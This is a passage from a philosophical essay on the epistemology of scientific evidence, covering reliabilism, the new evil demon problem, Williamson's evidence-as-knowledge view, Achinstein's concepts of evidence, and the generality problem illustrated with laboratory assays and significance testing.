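The case of two students shows why the second condition matters. One finds a pile of laboratory protocols, nearly all of them worthless, picks one without looking, and happens to get an excellent assay. Her results from then on will be mostly true, but only because she was lucky in her pick. The other learns the same assay from a competent instructor, or tests it on samples of known strength before adopting it. People who acquire methods in these ways usually end up with reliable ones. Both students now follow the same procedure equally well, but only the second is justified in believing the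 results.

This changes what a reliabilist should say about the third laboratory, which had a fresh reagent but no reason to trust its assay. Its staff are justified if they learned the assay in a reliable way, even if they can no longer say anything in its favour, but not if they picked it at random. Internalists will still think that something is missing, because this condition doesn't require the staff to have reasons now.

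The boundary between processes and methods isn't sharp, and Alston notes that Goldman said little about how to draw it. Alston counts inference to the best explanation as a method, since we are hardly born able to do it. If he is right, most scientific reasoning consists of methods, and the question of how researchers acquired them arises for almost all of it.

### Is reliability enough?

BonJour's Norman is the best-known case of a reliable process that doesn't seem to justify belief. Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence either way about whether such a power is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, and he has no other evidence on the matter. BonJour holds that Norman's belief isn't justified, because Norman has no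 reason, from his own point of view, to think it is true.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 Truetemp case is similar. A surgeon has implanted a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and makes him believe the correct figure, such as 104 degrees. He has no idea why he has these beliefs and has never checked them against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has accurate information but not knowledge. If he lacks knowledge because he lacks justification, the case also counts against reliabilism about justification.

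One reply is that these people have defeaters. Goldman argued in 1986 that Norman should distrust his belief because, if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed other beliefs that came to him for no apparent reason and mostly checked out. He has noticed none, so he probably isn't clairvoyant. Truetemp could likewise wonder why exact temperatures keep occurring to him. This reply probably explains much of how readers react to the cases, since they know that people who trust sudden convictions about the President are usually wrong. But BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence either way. To take this seriously, we have to imagine someone who knows almost nothing about how people find things out, and it is less obvious that such a person is doing anything wrong. A small child trusts her eyes without evidence that they are reliable, and reliabilists count her beliefs as justified.

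Virtue reliabilists such as Sosa and Greco reply that the process must also be an intellectual virtue, roughly a stable ability that belongs to the thinker. Truetemp's device doesn't qualify if it is merely something a surgeon put there. In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham makes this idea more exact by holding that a process justifies a person's beliefs only if forming true beliefs reliably is its function for that person. A process can get a function through natural selection, trial-and-error learning, or helping to maintain the organism. Truetemp's device got its function from its designer, so it doesn't yet have a function for Truetemp himself.

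This approach plausibly explains how Truetemp's situation could improve. If he came to rely on the device because its figures kept proving right, it could acquire the function it lacks. An internalist will point out that by then he would also have evidence that the device works, which makes it hard to tell whether the function or the evidence is responsible for the improvement. The approach leaves Norman's case unsettled, because BonJour doesn't say where the clairvoyance came from. If Norman's ancestors evolved it, as ours evolved sight, his belief may satisfy Graham's condition, and the intuition that it is unjustified would remain unexplained.

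Alston makes a larger concession. In his version of the case, a man keeps finding himself with accurate beliefs about the weather around the world, for example that it is 66 degrees and raining in Bombay. Alston thinks the man knows that it is raining but isn't justified in believing it, because he has no ground for the belief. Alston therefore requires a justified belief to have a ground that reliably indicates its truth and that the believer is aware of, or could easily become aware of. The believer doesn't have to be aware that the ground is reliable. Evidentialist reliabilists have since developed the same idea in terms of evidence. Norman doesn't meet Alston's condition, but the analyst does, because she is aware of the reading.

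Other externalists think the verdict on Norman is unreliable. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a white friend's home. The friend's father is welcoming and generous, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. When she goes over the evening, she can't identify anything he did to support this, and would say that she "just knows". He is in fact racist, and Nour has unconsciously picked up subtle cues in his behaviour. Srinivasan holds that her belief is justified and that she knows he is racist. Yet, like Norman, she seems to have only a reliable sensitivity and no reason she can point to.

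Internalists can look for a difference between Nour and Norman. Nour saw and heard her host, so the cues left traces in her mind that a mentalist might count as evidence, whereas Norman's clairvoyance left only a belief. She also presumably knows that people often sense hostility before they can say what gave it away. But access internalists can't appeal to the traces, since she can't retrieve the cues by reflection, and appealing to what she knows about sensing hostility brings back the kind of background knowledge that Goldman used against Norman. We may also be siding with Nour because her belief matters morally and she is the one facing racism. To check, we could ask whether we feel the same about a guest who "just knows", from equally subtle cues, that his host dislikes the soup. Many people would probably still say that he knows, but they may be less sure that he is justified.

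A second case of Srinivasan's is also a problem for Goldman's view. Charles reliably detects classism at his college. The head of the college, who is also from a working-class background, assures him that he is being oversensitive, but Charles keeps his belief. Srinivasan thinks he is justified. But Charles resembles the man who ignored his parents' story about amnesia. If he could have given the testimony its proper weight and would then have dropped his belief, Goldman's condition on available processes implies that the belief is unjustified. So anyone who agrees with Srinivasan about Charles has to deny that misleading testimony from an apparently trustworthy source always defeats justification.

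### Is reliability necessary?

The most influential objection to reliabilism concerns people whose belief-forming processes are unreliable through no fault of their own. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) asked readers to imagine that a powerful demon or malevolent scientist has secretly made our perception, memory and inference unreliable, while our experiences and reasoning remain just as they are now. They concluded that we would be just as well justified as we are now, although reliabilism implies that we would not be justified at all.

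Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem. The old one was Descartes's worry that we can't rule the demon out, so that we may know nothing about the world. The new problem takes for granted that we do know things and compares us with someone who is less fortunate. Graham calls the two people Norma and Vicki. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki floats in a vat, where a computer gives her exactly the experiences that Norma has, and nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. The argument is short:

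1. Vicki is as justified in her beliefs as Norma is in hers.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Several of the replies keep the first premise and change where we measure reliability. Goldman had already discussed the reverse problem in 1979. In a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, wishful thinking is reliable, but it doesn't seem to justify beliefs. One of his suggestions was to consider only how reliable a process is when nobody is deliberately arranging the world to make people's beliefs true or false. This handles both demon cases, but Graham objects that it makes justification depend too much on whether anyone is interfering. If a benevolent God designed the world so that our senses would work, we would surely not lose all our perceptual justification. We also constantly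 rearrange our own surroundings, for instance by turning on the lights to see better.

In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring reliability in *normal worlds*, meaning those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Perception is reliable in such worlds, so Vicki is justified. Goldman gave this up within two years. The proposal doesn't specify whose beliefs count, or which of them, and Pollock and Cruz pointed out that the beliefs might be crazy. If most people believed in witchcraft, normal worlds would contain witches. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* notes, the proposal also has the odd result that our general beliefs about the world become almost trivially justified.

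A simpler test is whether the process is reliable in the actual world. This test doesn't depend on what people believe, but a case that Goldman credits to Cohen counts against both versions. In this case, people in another possible world detect clairvoyance waves as accurately as we detect light. Their clairvoyant beliefs seem justified, but clairvoyance isn't reliable in the actual world or in worlds that match our picture of it. Denying that these people are justified looks like prejudice in favour of our own senses.

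Sosa and Comesaña try to avoid this by letting the standard depend on who is speaking. The phrase "our actual world" refers to the speaker's own world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's own location. When we say that Vicki is justified, we mean that her processes are reliable in our world, and they are. When the clairvoyants call their own beliefs justified, they are right too. But we say something false if we call the clairvoyants justified, and Vicki says something false if she calls herself justified. Sosa softens this result by recognising a second kind of justification, which depends on reliability in the believer's own world, but Vicki lacks that kind. Goldman also doubted that ordinary people switch between two standards in this way.

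Tyler Burge and Graham measure reliability in *normal circumstances*, which are roughly those in which the capacity developed. Human sight developed where light bounces off objects into eyes, and it works well there. Vicki has this kind of sight, so she is justified, and so are the clairvoyants. This version handles the cases better than the others, but it needs an explanation of why success in one place should justify beliefs in another. Graham illustrates the problem with the Scottish banknotes in his wallet, which would buy coffee in Glasgow but not in a New Jersey café.

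Graham's answer relies on the idea of a function. We can understand what it is for a heart to work properly only by reference to hearts that succeeded in pumping blood, but a heart can keep working properly for a while with no blood to pump. Similarly, Vicki's sight can work properly in the vat, and Graham treats this as the lowest of several grades of justification. Norma also has a higher grade because she is in normal circumstances. That result is sensible, but it falls short of the first premise, which says that the two are equally justified. A mental duplicate whose faculties had no history of success would lack even the lowest grade, so internalists won't be satisfied.

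A different strategy is to distinguish two kinds of justification and give Vicki one of them. In 1983 Lehrer and Cohen themselves said that a victim of the demon has *personal* justification, which depends on what she accepts, but lacks *verific* justification, which depends on what would remain if we removed her errors. In 1988 Goldman distinguished *strong* justification, which requires a reliable process, from *weak* justification, which a belief has if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. On his account Vicki's beliefs are weakly justified and Norma's are strongly justified. BonJour objected that giving them different kinds of justification fails to capture the intuition that Vicki is *no less* justified than Norma.

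Goldman could drop the requirement that the process be unreliable, so that weak justification is just blamelessness and both women have it. But then someone brainwashed by a cult may have it too, and Vicki seems better justified than that person. Kent Bach and Mylan Engel instead say that Vicki *herself* is justified in believing what she does, although her *beliefs* are not justified. Critics reply that if she is justified in believing something, then her belief is justified. It sounds strange to tell someone that she is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her, but that her belief is unjustified.

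The remaining option is to reject the first premise. Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor hold that Vicki's beliefs aren't justified, because justification is a good route to the truth and she doesn't have one. Sosa calls this response "heroic". Its defenders usually grant that Vicki is rational, and some other externalists say she has an excuse. Cohen objected in 1984 that justification is a normative notion, and that we shouldn't hold people responsible for circumstances they couldn't know about. Externalists can reply, as they do to the argument from responsibility, that being blameless is not the same as being justified.

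The drawback of this response is that externalists have to explain separately why Vicki is better placed than the brainwashed believer, who may also have an excuse. If they say that she is rational and he isn't, internalists will reply, as Cohen did, that rationality is what they meant by justification. The heroic response therefore protects reliabilism, but it may no longer address what internalists mean by justification. Its advantage over the other responses is that it preserves the original argument from truth. Externalists who say instead that Vicki's beliefs are justified because her eyes would work somewhere else have to give up the claim that her justification makes those beliefs likely to be true.

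Srinivasan offers a reason to be less confident about the first premise. In her example, Radha's husband regularly beats her, and she believes that she deserves it. Her family and everyone else in her community agree, and her belief seems right to her when she reflects on it. Like Vicki, she has done as well as she can with what she has, but Srinivasan thinks her belief clearly isn't justified. *Radical Externalism* presents the case as an exact parallel to the brain in a vat. Internalists may answer that we are reacting to how terrible the belief is, or that Radha's own suffering gives her some evidence against it. Those answers have some force, but they show that our reactions depend on more than whether a person has reasoned well from her point of view.

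The second laboratory is like Vicki's world on a small scale, and the replies differ over it in the same way. But one could treat the two cases differently, because a laboratory chooses its assay and can test it with distilled water. Nobody chooses to rely on perception, and Vicki has nothing independent of her experiences to check them against. This difference gives externalists some reason to judge a method by how it performs where researchers actually use it, even if they are more lenient about eyesight.

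## What is scientific evidence, and who must have it?

Evidentialists explain justification by evidence alone, but people use the word "evidence" for very different things. Detectives and archaeologists use it for physical objects they collect or dig up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), philosophers have identified evidence with private sensations, the stimulation of sensory receptors, reports of observations and known propositions. Evans (2024), in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, observes that no definition of statistical evidence is generally accepted.

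The choice between theories of evidence matters because evidentialism leads to internalism only if internal duplicates always have the same evidence, which is true on some of these theories and false on others.

### Three answers and a faulty meter

Suppose a chemist dips a pH meter into a solution and it reads 7.2. The meter is faulty and shows 7.2 in any liquid, and the solution's real pH is 6.5, but she has no reason to suspect this. She concludes that the pH is 7.2, and so infers that an enzyme she is studying will work in the solution. Her colleague, who is her internal duplicate, gets the same reading from a working meter in a solution whose pH really is 7.2.

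If evidence consists of mental states, the chemist's evidence includes her experience of seeing 7.2 on the display and her memory of calibrating the meter. Feldman and Conee hold a view of this kind. So did David Lewis, who counted only perceptual experiences and apparent memories as evidence, as Kelly (2025) reports in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*. The colleague's experiences and memories are just like the chemist's, so on this view his evidence is just as good.

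If evidence consists of propositions that may be false, it can include the proposition that the pH is 7.2. Both chemists have good reason to believe this and use it as a premise when they reason about the enzyme. *Scientific Evidence and the Internalism–Externalism Distinction* (Egeland 2021) describes an internalist version of this view, on which a person's evidence consists of propositions that her beliefs or experiences represent as true. The view needs some further condition, since a wild guess is also a belief and isn't evidence for anything.

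If evidence consists of known facts, the chemist's evidence includes the fact that the display reads 7.2. It doesn't include the claim that the pH is 7.2, because that claim is false and nobody can know a falsehood. Her colleague knows both the reading and the pH. They infer the pH from the same display reading, but only he has the pH as evidence about the enzyme.

### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson defended the view that evidence is what one knows in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He abbreviates it as E = K, meaning that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows and nothing else. His case has several parts:

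1. Evidence consists of propositions. Scientists use evidence to rule hypotheses out and to make them more or less probable, and they look for hypotheses that explain it. Williamson thinks that only propositions can play these roles.
2. The propositions are true. Anything inconsistent with the evidence must be false. But if a falsehood could be evidence, the truth that contradicts it would be inconsistent with the evidence.
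3. A justified true belief isn't enough. Suppose a woman watches a film of someone drawing balls from a bag. Every ball so far has been red, so she justifiably believes that the next one is red too. She is right, but she hasn't seen it and doesn't know. Her evidence rules out the hypothesis that the first ball was black. It doesn't seem to rule out the hypothesis that the next one is black, as it would if her justified true belief were part of it.

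Williamson also appeals to scientific practice. The evidence that the sun is larger than the earth, he argues, is "the sort of thing which is made public in scientific journals", not anyone's present experience. Kelly adds that scientists infer, rather than observe, much of the evidence they cite. Climate scientists, for example, cite the warming of the oceans as evidence of global warming, but they inferred that warming by comparing temperatures from different times. E = K allows for this because, on that view, anything a person knows is evidence, however they came to know it.

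The case of the two chemists conflicts with internalism because they are internal duplicates with different evidence. Internalists who are also evidentialists must deny that the chemists' evidence differs. Williamson calls this a severe constraint because it excludes from evidence the sort of facts that scientists publish.

Egeland objects that the second part of the argument begs the question. Someone who thinks that falsehoods can be evidence will say only that a claim inconsistent with the evidence is probably false. His main example comes from atomic physics. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the light that atoms emit by supposing that electrons orbit the nucleus, and his theory matched the spectrum of ionised helium to five significant figures. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld extended the theory and derived a formula, still used today, for the fine detail of hydrogen's spectrum. By 1920 almost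 all physicists accepted the theory, which turned out to be false. Egeland argues that it was still evidence for other hypotheses at the time. If false theories can't be evidence, he says, then most of what past scientists concluded from their best theories was unjustified, and the same may be true of our own conclusions.

That consequence doesn't follow from E = K alone. Physicists in 1920 knew what the spectral lines were and knew that Sommerfeld's formula predicted them. These facts made the theory probable, and so made whatever followed from it probable too, even though the theory itself wasn't evidence. Likewise, astronomers who treat planets as points without size, another of Egeland's examples, know that this gives nearly correct orbits. But Williamson can't fully use this reply, because he has since argued that only true beliefs are justified.

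E = K is harder to defend for people who know almost nothing about their surroundings, such as Vicki in her vat. Williamson originally answered that such a person still knows how things appear to her, and that this is evidence for what she believes. But John Pollock and Joseph Cruz hold that people rarely form beliefs about appearances. When people see a red wall, they usually believe only that there is a red wall. Kelly therefore imagines two victims of the demon whose beliefs about the world respond to appearances in the same way, although only one also forms beliefs about the appearances. E = K seems to imply that only she has evidence for her beliefs about the world, yet the extra beliefs hardly seem to matter. By 2023 Williamson had given up the claim that the victims' evidence supports their beliefs, and said instead that they have good habits of thought in bad conditions. Kelly thinks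 this was a mistake. He compares the demon to a murderer who plants the butler's fingerprints on the weapon, which fools rational people by giving them misleading evidence.

The chemist is a much easier case than Vicki. People who use instruments read the display and often write the number down before they conclude anything, so she knows that the meter reads 7.2. Under E = K, that fact can support her belief about the pH.

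Kelly himself holds that evidence includes both known facts and experiences. When he has a headache, the pain seems to justify his belief that he has one, not a proposition he knows about the pain. His evidence for global warming, by contrast, includes the fact that glaciers are retreating. Schellenberg, in *Experience and Evidence*, also argues that perception provides evidence of both kinds. On this view, the colleague has all the chemist's evidence and the fact about the pH as well. One might object that this fact is redundant if the rest of her evidence is already enough to justify the belief about the enzyme. Kelly answers that stronger evidence can put someone in a position to know what he would otherwise only be justified in believing. That seems right, but it makes his externalism less of a threat to internalists, because the two chemists can still be justified in the same beliefs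 even though their evidence differs.

### Must evidence be public?

Scientists have long wanted evidence that other people can check. Robert Boyle insisted that witnessing an experiment should be a collective act, and Carl Hempel required evidence that "can be secured by different observers". Rudolf Carnap began by treating private sense experiences as the basis of all empirical knowledge, and abandoned this largely because he came to think that they couldn't support a science people have in common. Kelly, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, has turned this tradition into an argument against the mental-state view:

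1. Different scientists can have the same piece of evidence.
2. Nobody can have another person's mental states.
3. So scientific evidence does not consist of mental states.

Two people looking at the same display have similar experiences, and an internalist could say that this similarity is enough for shared evidence. Kelly doubts that it would provide the objectivity people want from such evidence. In the encyclopedia, he suggests that the natural candidates for public evidence are physical objects and events involving them, such as the spots on a patient's skin.

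The first premise isn't true of all science. Goldman pointed out in 1997 that cognitive scientists rely on subjects' reports of their own experiences. Others can read the reports but can't have the experiences. Still, the premise seems true of most evidence in physics or chemistry, so internalists need to answer the argument.

Egeland first argues that physical objects are not yet evidence that a person has, since a bone fragment on a table doesn't justify anyone in believing anything until someone becomes aware of it. He then says that scientists share evidence both by making the same observations and by reading each other's papers and attending each other's talks. Physical objects could explain the first kind of sharing but not the second, because reading a paper about a bone fragment doesn't give the reader the fragment. Finally, he separates a mental state from its content, the proposition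 it represents as true. Thousands of people can believe the proposition that the pH is 7.2, even though the chemist's own belief is hers alone. If evidence consists of such contents, observers can share it by having separate experiences with the same content, and readers can acquire it from testimony. Egeland concludes that the publicity of evidence doesn't favour externalism.

This reply to the three-line argument succeeds. Internalists can accept the argument's conclusion, that evidence doesn't consist of mental states, and still hold that a person's mental states determine which propositions are her evidence. But the reply defeats only one externalist theory. E = K also explains both kinds of sharing, because known facts can appear in journals too, and a person has to take them in before she knows them. Kelly makes this point himself in his later work.

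Shared contents also probably don't provide everything people wanted from publicity. If a paper reports invented data and everyone believes it, its readers share their evidence perfectly. Boyle and Hempel wanted other people to be able to find such errors. Internalists can explain part of how this works, since a different result from a repeated experiment becomes a defeater for anyone who hears of it. But their theory of evidence doesn't explain why agreement between laboratories is a sign of truth. If two laboratories both borrow the faulty pH meter, their agreement will be worthless. To distinguish this from agreement that does indicate truth, one has to mention how the instruments are connected to the solution. Internalists may do so, as long as they treat the connection as a condition of getting things right and not of being justified.

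Many philosophers of mind think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If so, internal duplicates in different surroundings could have thoughts with different contents, and so different evidence, which is a further difficulty for internalism. Egeland thinks internalists can probably accept this theory of content, though he grants that it would be odd to call someone an internalist who accepted it and also held that such contents justify beliefs.

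### Achinstein's four concepts

The discussion so far has treated evidence as something a person has. But Koplik spots, small spots in the mouth, were a sign of measles before any doctor discovered the connection. A doctor who sees them but has never heard of the connection has no reason yet to diagnose measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates evidence that reliably indicates something from evidence that makes it reasonable to believe it. The chemist's reading is evidence only in the second sense. It makes it reasonable for her to believe that the pH is 7.2, but it indicates nothing about the pH because the meter is stuck.

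Achinstein draws finer distinctions in *The Book of Evidence* (2001), and one of his historical examples helps explain them. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz sent cathode rays, the beams that cross a nearly empty glass tube when a current runs through it, between electrified plates. If the rays were charged, the plates should have bent them. Hertz saw no bending and concluded that the rays weren't charged. In 1897 J. J. Thomson pumped out more of the gas and found that the plates did bend the rays (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Experiment in Physics*). The gas left in Hertz's tube had screened the rays from the plates.

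*Subjective evidence* is whatever a person takes to be evidence. Hertz's result was subjective evidence for Hertz. This concept is at the internalist end of the spectrum, but it is more permissive than most internalists would want because it doesn't require the person to be reasonable in taking something as evidence.

*Evidence relative to an epistemic situation*, or ES evidence, does require this. Newman (2012), in *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*, explains it as what it is reasonable to treat as evidence given the beliefs of those in the situation. Hertz's result qualifies, since physicists of his time had no good reason to think that the remaining gas mattered. Of the four, ES evidence is closest to what internalists mean by evidence.

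*Potential evidence* doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The reported fact must be true and the reasoning from it to the hypothesis correct, but the hypothesis may still be false. In one of Achinstein's examples, Sam has spots that nearly always come from measles, but tests show that he has a rare virus that causes the same spots in 1% of cases. The spots are still potential evidence of measles. Hertz's result doesn't seem to qualify, because the tube held so much gas that the rays would have gone straight whether or not they were charged.

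*Veridical evidence* is the most externalist. A fact *e* is veridical evidence for a hypothesis *h*, given background information *b*, when

1. the probability that *e* and *h* have an explanatory connection, given *e* and *b*, is more than ½;
2. *e*, *b* and *h* are all true;
3. *e* does not entail *h*; and
4. *e* and *h* really do have an explanatory connection, because one correctly explains the other or something else explains both.

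Sam's spots don't meet the conditions because he doesn't have measles, and Hertz's result doesn't meet them because the rays are charged. The bending Thomson saw does meet them, since the charge on the rays explains it. Achinstein includes the first condition because he thinks that raising a hypothesis's probability isn't enough. For example, the news that the Olympic champion Mark Spitz has gone swimming makes it slightly more likely that he has drowned, but it isn't evidence that he has.

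Achinstein holds that scientists seek veridical evidence. Philip Kitcher objected that telling them to seek it is like telling them to believe the truth without saying how to recognise it. Achinstein answered that he was defining "evidence", not explaining how to find out whether one has it. But this doesn't show that scientists need the concept. Leplin, in *Philosophy of Science Matters*, reports that several critics, including Kitcher, Helen Longino and Kent Staley, think ES evidence and truth are enough. Staley also asks how secure a claim about evidence is against possible errors. Leplin adds that Achinstein's account can't easily handle Darwin's view that the way species fall into groups was real but inconclusive evidence for branching evolution. On Achinstein's account, evidence must be strong enough to justify belief, so a fact can't be real evidence and leave the matter open.

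Newman compares the dispute to the one between internalists and externalists, and considers it premature to call either concept more important. The comparison is imperfect because externalists about justification usually allow justified beliefs to be false, so they don't need evidence to be veridical. A reliabilist could settle for potential evidence, provided that the researcher responds to it reliably.

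### Evidence in a large collaboration

Suppose three thousand physicists announce a new particle. One team calibrated the detector, another wrote the software that reconstructs collisions, and a third did the statistics. None of them has seen all the data.

Each member can still have evidence for the particle through testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how someone who can't see or assess the weather data may treat a competent meteorologist's forecast as a proxy for the data. A statistician in the collaboration can treat the calibration team's report the same way. Her evidence is then partly about her colleagues, and she would be mistaken to count their confidence as further support for the particle if it rests on data she has already used. If all the members made this mistake, the collaboration could become more and more confident without collecting any new data.

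The collaboration itself may also have evidence. Kelly says that on Williamson's account whatever is known is evidence "for the person or group who knows it", but this does not settle what it takes for a group to know something. If every member must know it, the collaboration has almost no evidence about its detector, but if one member is enough, it has too much. For example, if a technician notices a loose cable and tells nobody, it would be strange to say that the whole collaboration has evidence against its result, because nobody who decides what to publish can take the cable into account. A better proposal is that a group's evidence is what its members have established and made available to those who need it, for instance in an internal report. This resembles Feldman and Conee's distinction between having evidence and being able to get it.

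Internalists then have to say what is internal to a group. They could count only its members' mental states, but much of what the collaboration relies on, such as millions of recorded collisions and the detector's settings on a given day, may be in no one's mind. Alternatively, they could treat the shared records as the group's memory. The calibration certificate in the drawer would then be internal to the laboratory but external to each of its analysts.

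Counting the records makes better sense of how collaborations work, but internalists may find it hard to treat a database as part of a group's memory without also treating a notebook as part of an individual's. Egeland cites arguments that access internalism is incompatible with the mind extending into the world in this way. Counting the records also would not settle whether the collaboration is justified. A second collaboration could have the same records, and members with the same thoughts, but a detector without the loose cable. If nobody in the first had noticed the cable, internalists would have to count the two as equally justified, just as they do the two laboratories that tested the well.

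## Over which cases is a method's reliability measured?

Reliabilists would say that the collaboration with the loose cable is less justified than its twin, because its detector is less reliable. But suppose the detector worked perfectly for ten years before the cable came loose last week. It is very reliable over its whole history but unreliable over the past week. The same problem arises for the second laboratory's assay, which works with nearly every batch of reagent but not with the one the team used. Reliabilists have to decide which cases to count before they can say whether a belief is justified.

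### The generality problem

Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Conee and Feldman consider it fatal to process reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, a woman who knows her trees looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and believes there is a maple near the house. She is plainly justified. But since only types of process can be reliable, reliabilists have to say which type produced her belief.

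Suppose a woman looks through a window and comes to believe that the tree outside is a maple. The process that produced her belief belongs to endlessly many types, which differ in reliability. It is a case of vision, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because the window pane is solid, it is also a case of identifying a tree's species through a solid obstruction, which usually fails. Until reliabilists choose one of these types, their theory implies nothing about whether she is justified.

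A reliabilist could easily choose whichever type gives the verdict they already wanted, so Conee and Feldman ask for a general rule for choosing types that gives plausible verdicts. The rule must also be reliabilist, because a theory whose only types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence" would be evidentialism under another name.

Everyday types of belief-forming process are too broad. A quick glance can justify someone in believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not in believing that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. Very narrow types also cause trouble. Suppose each type includes only processes that start from the same visible features and end in the same belief. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, and gets nine. He has decided for no reason that nine is the magic number for elms, so he concludes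 that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, beliefs formed by this narrow type of process are always true, so his belief counts as justified if justification depends on the type's reliability.

### Evidence and algorithms

Juan Comesaña uses the believer's evidence to choose the type. Lyons explains in *Algorithm and Parameters* that the relevant type on this proposal is believing a particular claim on the basis of particular evidence. Evidentialists cannot easily object to the notion of basing, because they need it for their own account of well-founded belief. The proposal can also deal with the numerologist, since part of his evidence is an unjustified belief about the number nine.

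*Solving the Current Generality Problem* objects that these types are too specific, partly because all the beliefs of a given type have the same content. If that content is a mathematical theorem, they are all true. Someone who believed the theorem because of an irrelevant fact about the weather would then be using a perfectly reliable process.

James Beebe and Lyons instead draw on psychology to classify processes by their algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. For example, looking up a product in a table, adding repeatedly, and working digit by digit as children learn to do at school are different algorithms for multiplying two numbers. Beebe divides the types further, by every factor that affects how likely the resulting belief is to be true. Dutant and Olsson showed, and Lyons agrees, that this makes the types far too narrow. Whether the belief is true is one of those factors, so a true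 belief and a false one would never belong to the same type, and a belief would be justified if and only if it were true.

Lyons replaces Beebe's factors with *parameters*, psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way. Attention, mood and the contrast of the retinal image are parameters, but the day of the week and the truth of the belief are not. Recognising a dog and recognising a cat use the same algorithm if, as Lyons expects, no brain injury could destroy one ability and spare the other. This seems to be the best of the three proposals, because it picks out one type for each belief regardless of which verdict anyone wants. Its main drawback is that psychologists don't yet know most of the algorithms, so nobody can apply it to many actual beliefs.

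It also leaves half of the original question open, because Lyons separates the choice of a process from the choice of an environment in which to measure it and addresses only the first. The analysts at the two laboratories use the same algorithms with the same parameters, and differ only in their reagent, which belongs to the environment. Chemists partly answer the second question by validating an assay for a stated range of conditions. If the range is defined only by concentration and temperature, the bad batch counts as one case among many good ones, and the second team is justified. If the range also requires working reagent, the team used the assay outside it.

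Bishop (2009) argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that internalists also need a solution to the generality problem. He describes a doctor, Sandra, who wants to know whether a heart attack patient has a high risk of dying within thirty days. She uses a simple decision tree based on blood pressure, age and whether the heartbeat is fast, and she knows it predicts this risk more reliably than doctors do. The tree classifies the patient as low risk, and she believes this. Internalists will naturally say that she is justified because she knows her method is reliable. But her reasoning also belongs to countless unreliable types, and internalists have to explain why those types don't matter.

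In Bishop's example, Paula does thousands of sums from noon to 4:55 to balance her chequebook, then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by saying that they came from a highly reliable process, the one that produced her beliefs between noon and five. It isn't enough to say that she chose this method.

Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that process reliabilism has a generality problem of its own. Evidentialists can explain what is wrong with Paula. She knows that her last few beliefs came from wishful thinking, and this matters more than her average for the afternoon. Evidentialists can count everything a person knows about the various types without singling one out, but they still have to say how to weigh it. If Sandra learns that the decision tree has done badly with the thirty patients at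 her own hospital, it isn't obvious how much she should trust it there. So Bishop is right that anyone who relies on track records faces a version of the problem. It is worse for reliabilists, though, because their theory gives no verdicts without a solution.

### The same test in different fields

Researchers face the same problem when they ask how far to trust a positive result. To test whether a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, they commonly calculate how probable a difference at least as large as the one they found would be if the drug did nothing. If the probability is below 5%, they count the result as positive. At this level, about one in twenty false hypotheses will pass the test. The test's *power* is the probability that a true hypothesis will pass.

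Imagine a field in which researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power, and 100 of the hypotheses are true. Then 80 of the true ones pass, and so do 5% of the 900 false ones, which is 45. Of the 125 positive results, 64% are true. In general, if π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, P is the power and α is the significance level (here 0.05), then

share of positive results that are true = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α).

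The table compares this field with two others. Its last column treats a failure to pass as a verdict that the hypothesis is false.

| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Power | True positives | False positives | Positives that are true | All verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 93.5% |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 25 | 94% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 45 | 31% | 87.5% |

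The first two fields use the same test, but a positive result is much more likely to be true in the second. The truth ratio therefore depends on both the test and the field that uses it. Two researchers in different fields could run the same experiment, get the same data and think about them in the same way, yet differ in how reliable their positive results are.

Which researcher reliabilists consider more justified depends on which cases they count. If they count only positive results in each field, the researcher in the second field is more justified. If they count all results in each field, positive and negative, the researcher in the first field is. If they count every use of the test in every science, the two are equally justified. Counting only positive results seems most sensible, since each researcher believes her hypothesis because it passed the test. But the same reasoning favours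 counting still narrower types of result, such as positive results for hypotheses backed by a good theory, and it is unclear where to stop.

A high truth ratio can also come entirely from the field. In the third field, someone who rejected every hypothesis without testing it would be right 900 times out of 1,000, a better ratio than the test's. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, uses a similar case against reliabilism. In a factory where one widget in 1,000 is defective, a lazy worker stamps every widget "OK" without testing any, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. His careful colleague tests each widget with a detector and makes three mistakes in 1,000. The lazy worker has the better truth ratio, but Adler holds that only his colleague can know that a widget is sound.

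Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, explains the difference by separating two kinds of mistake. Out of a million widgets, the lazy worker passes all 1,000 defective ones. His colleague passes only about three of them, but she also rejects about 2,997 good ones. Roush would judge the workers by their *error probabilities*, which are how likely each is to give the wrong verdict when a widget is defective and when it is sound. These probabilities needn't change when the share of defective widgets does, so they can describe a method independently of where people use it.

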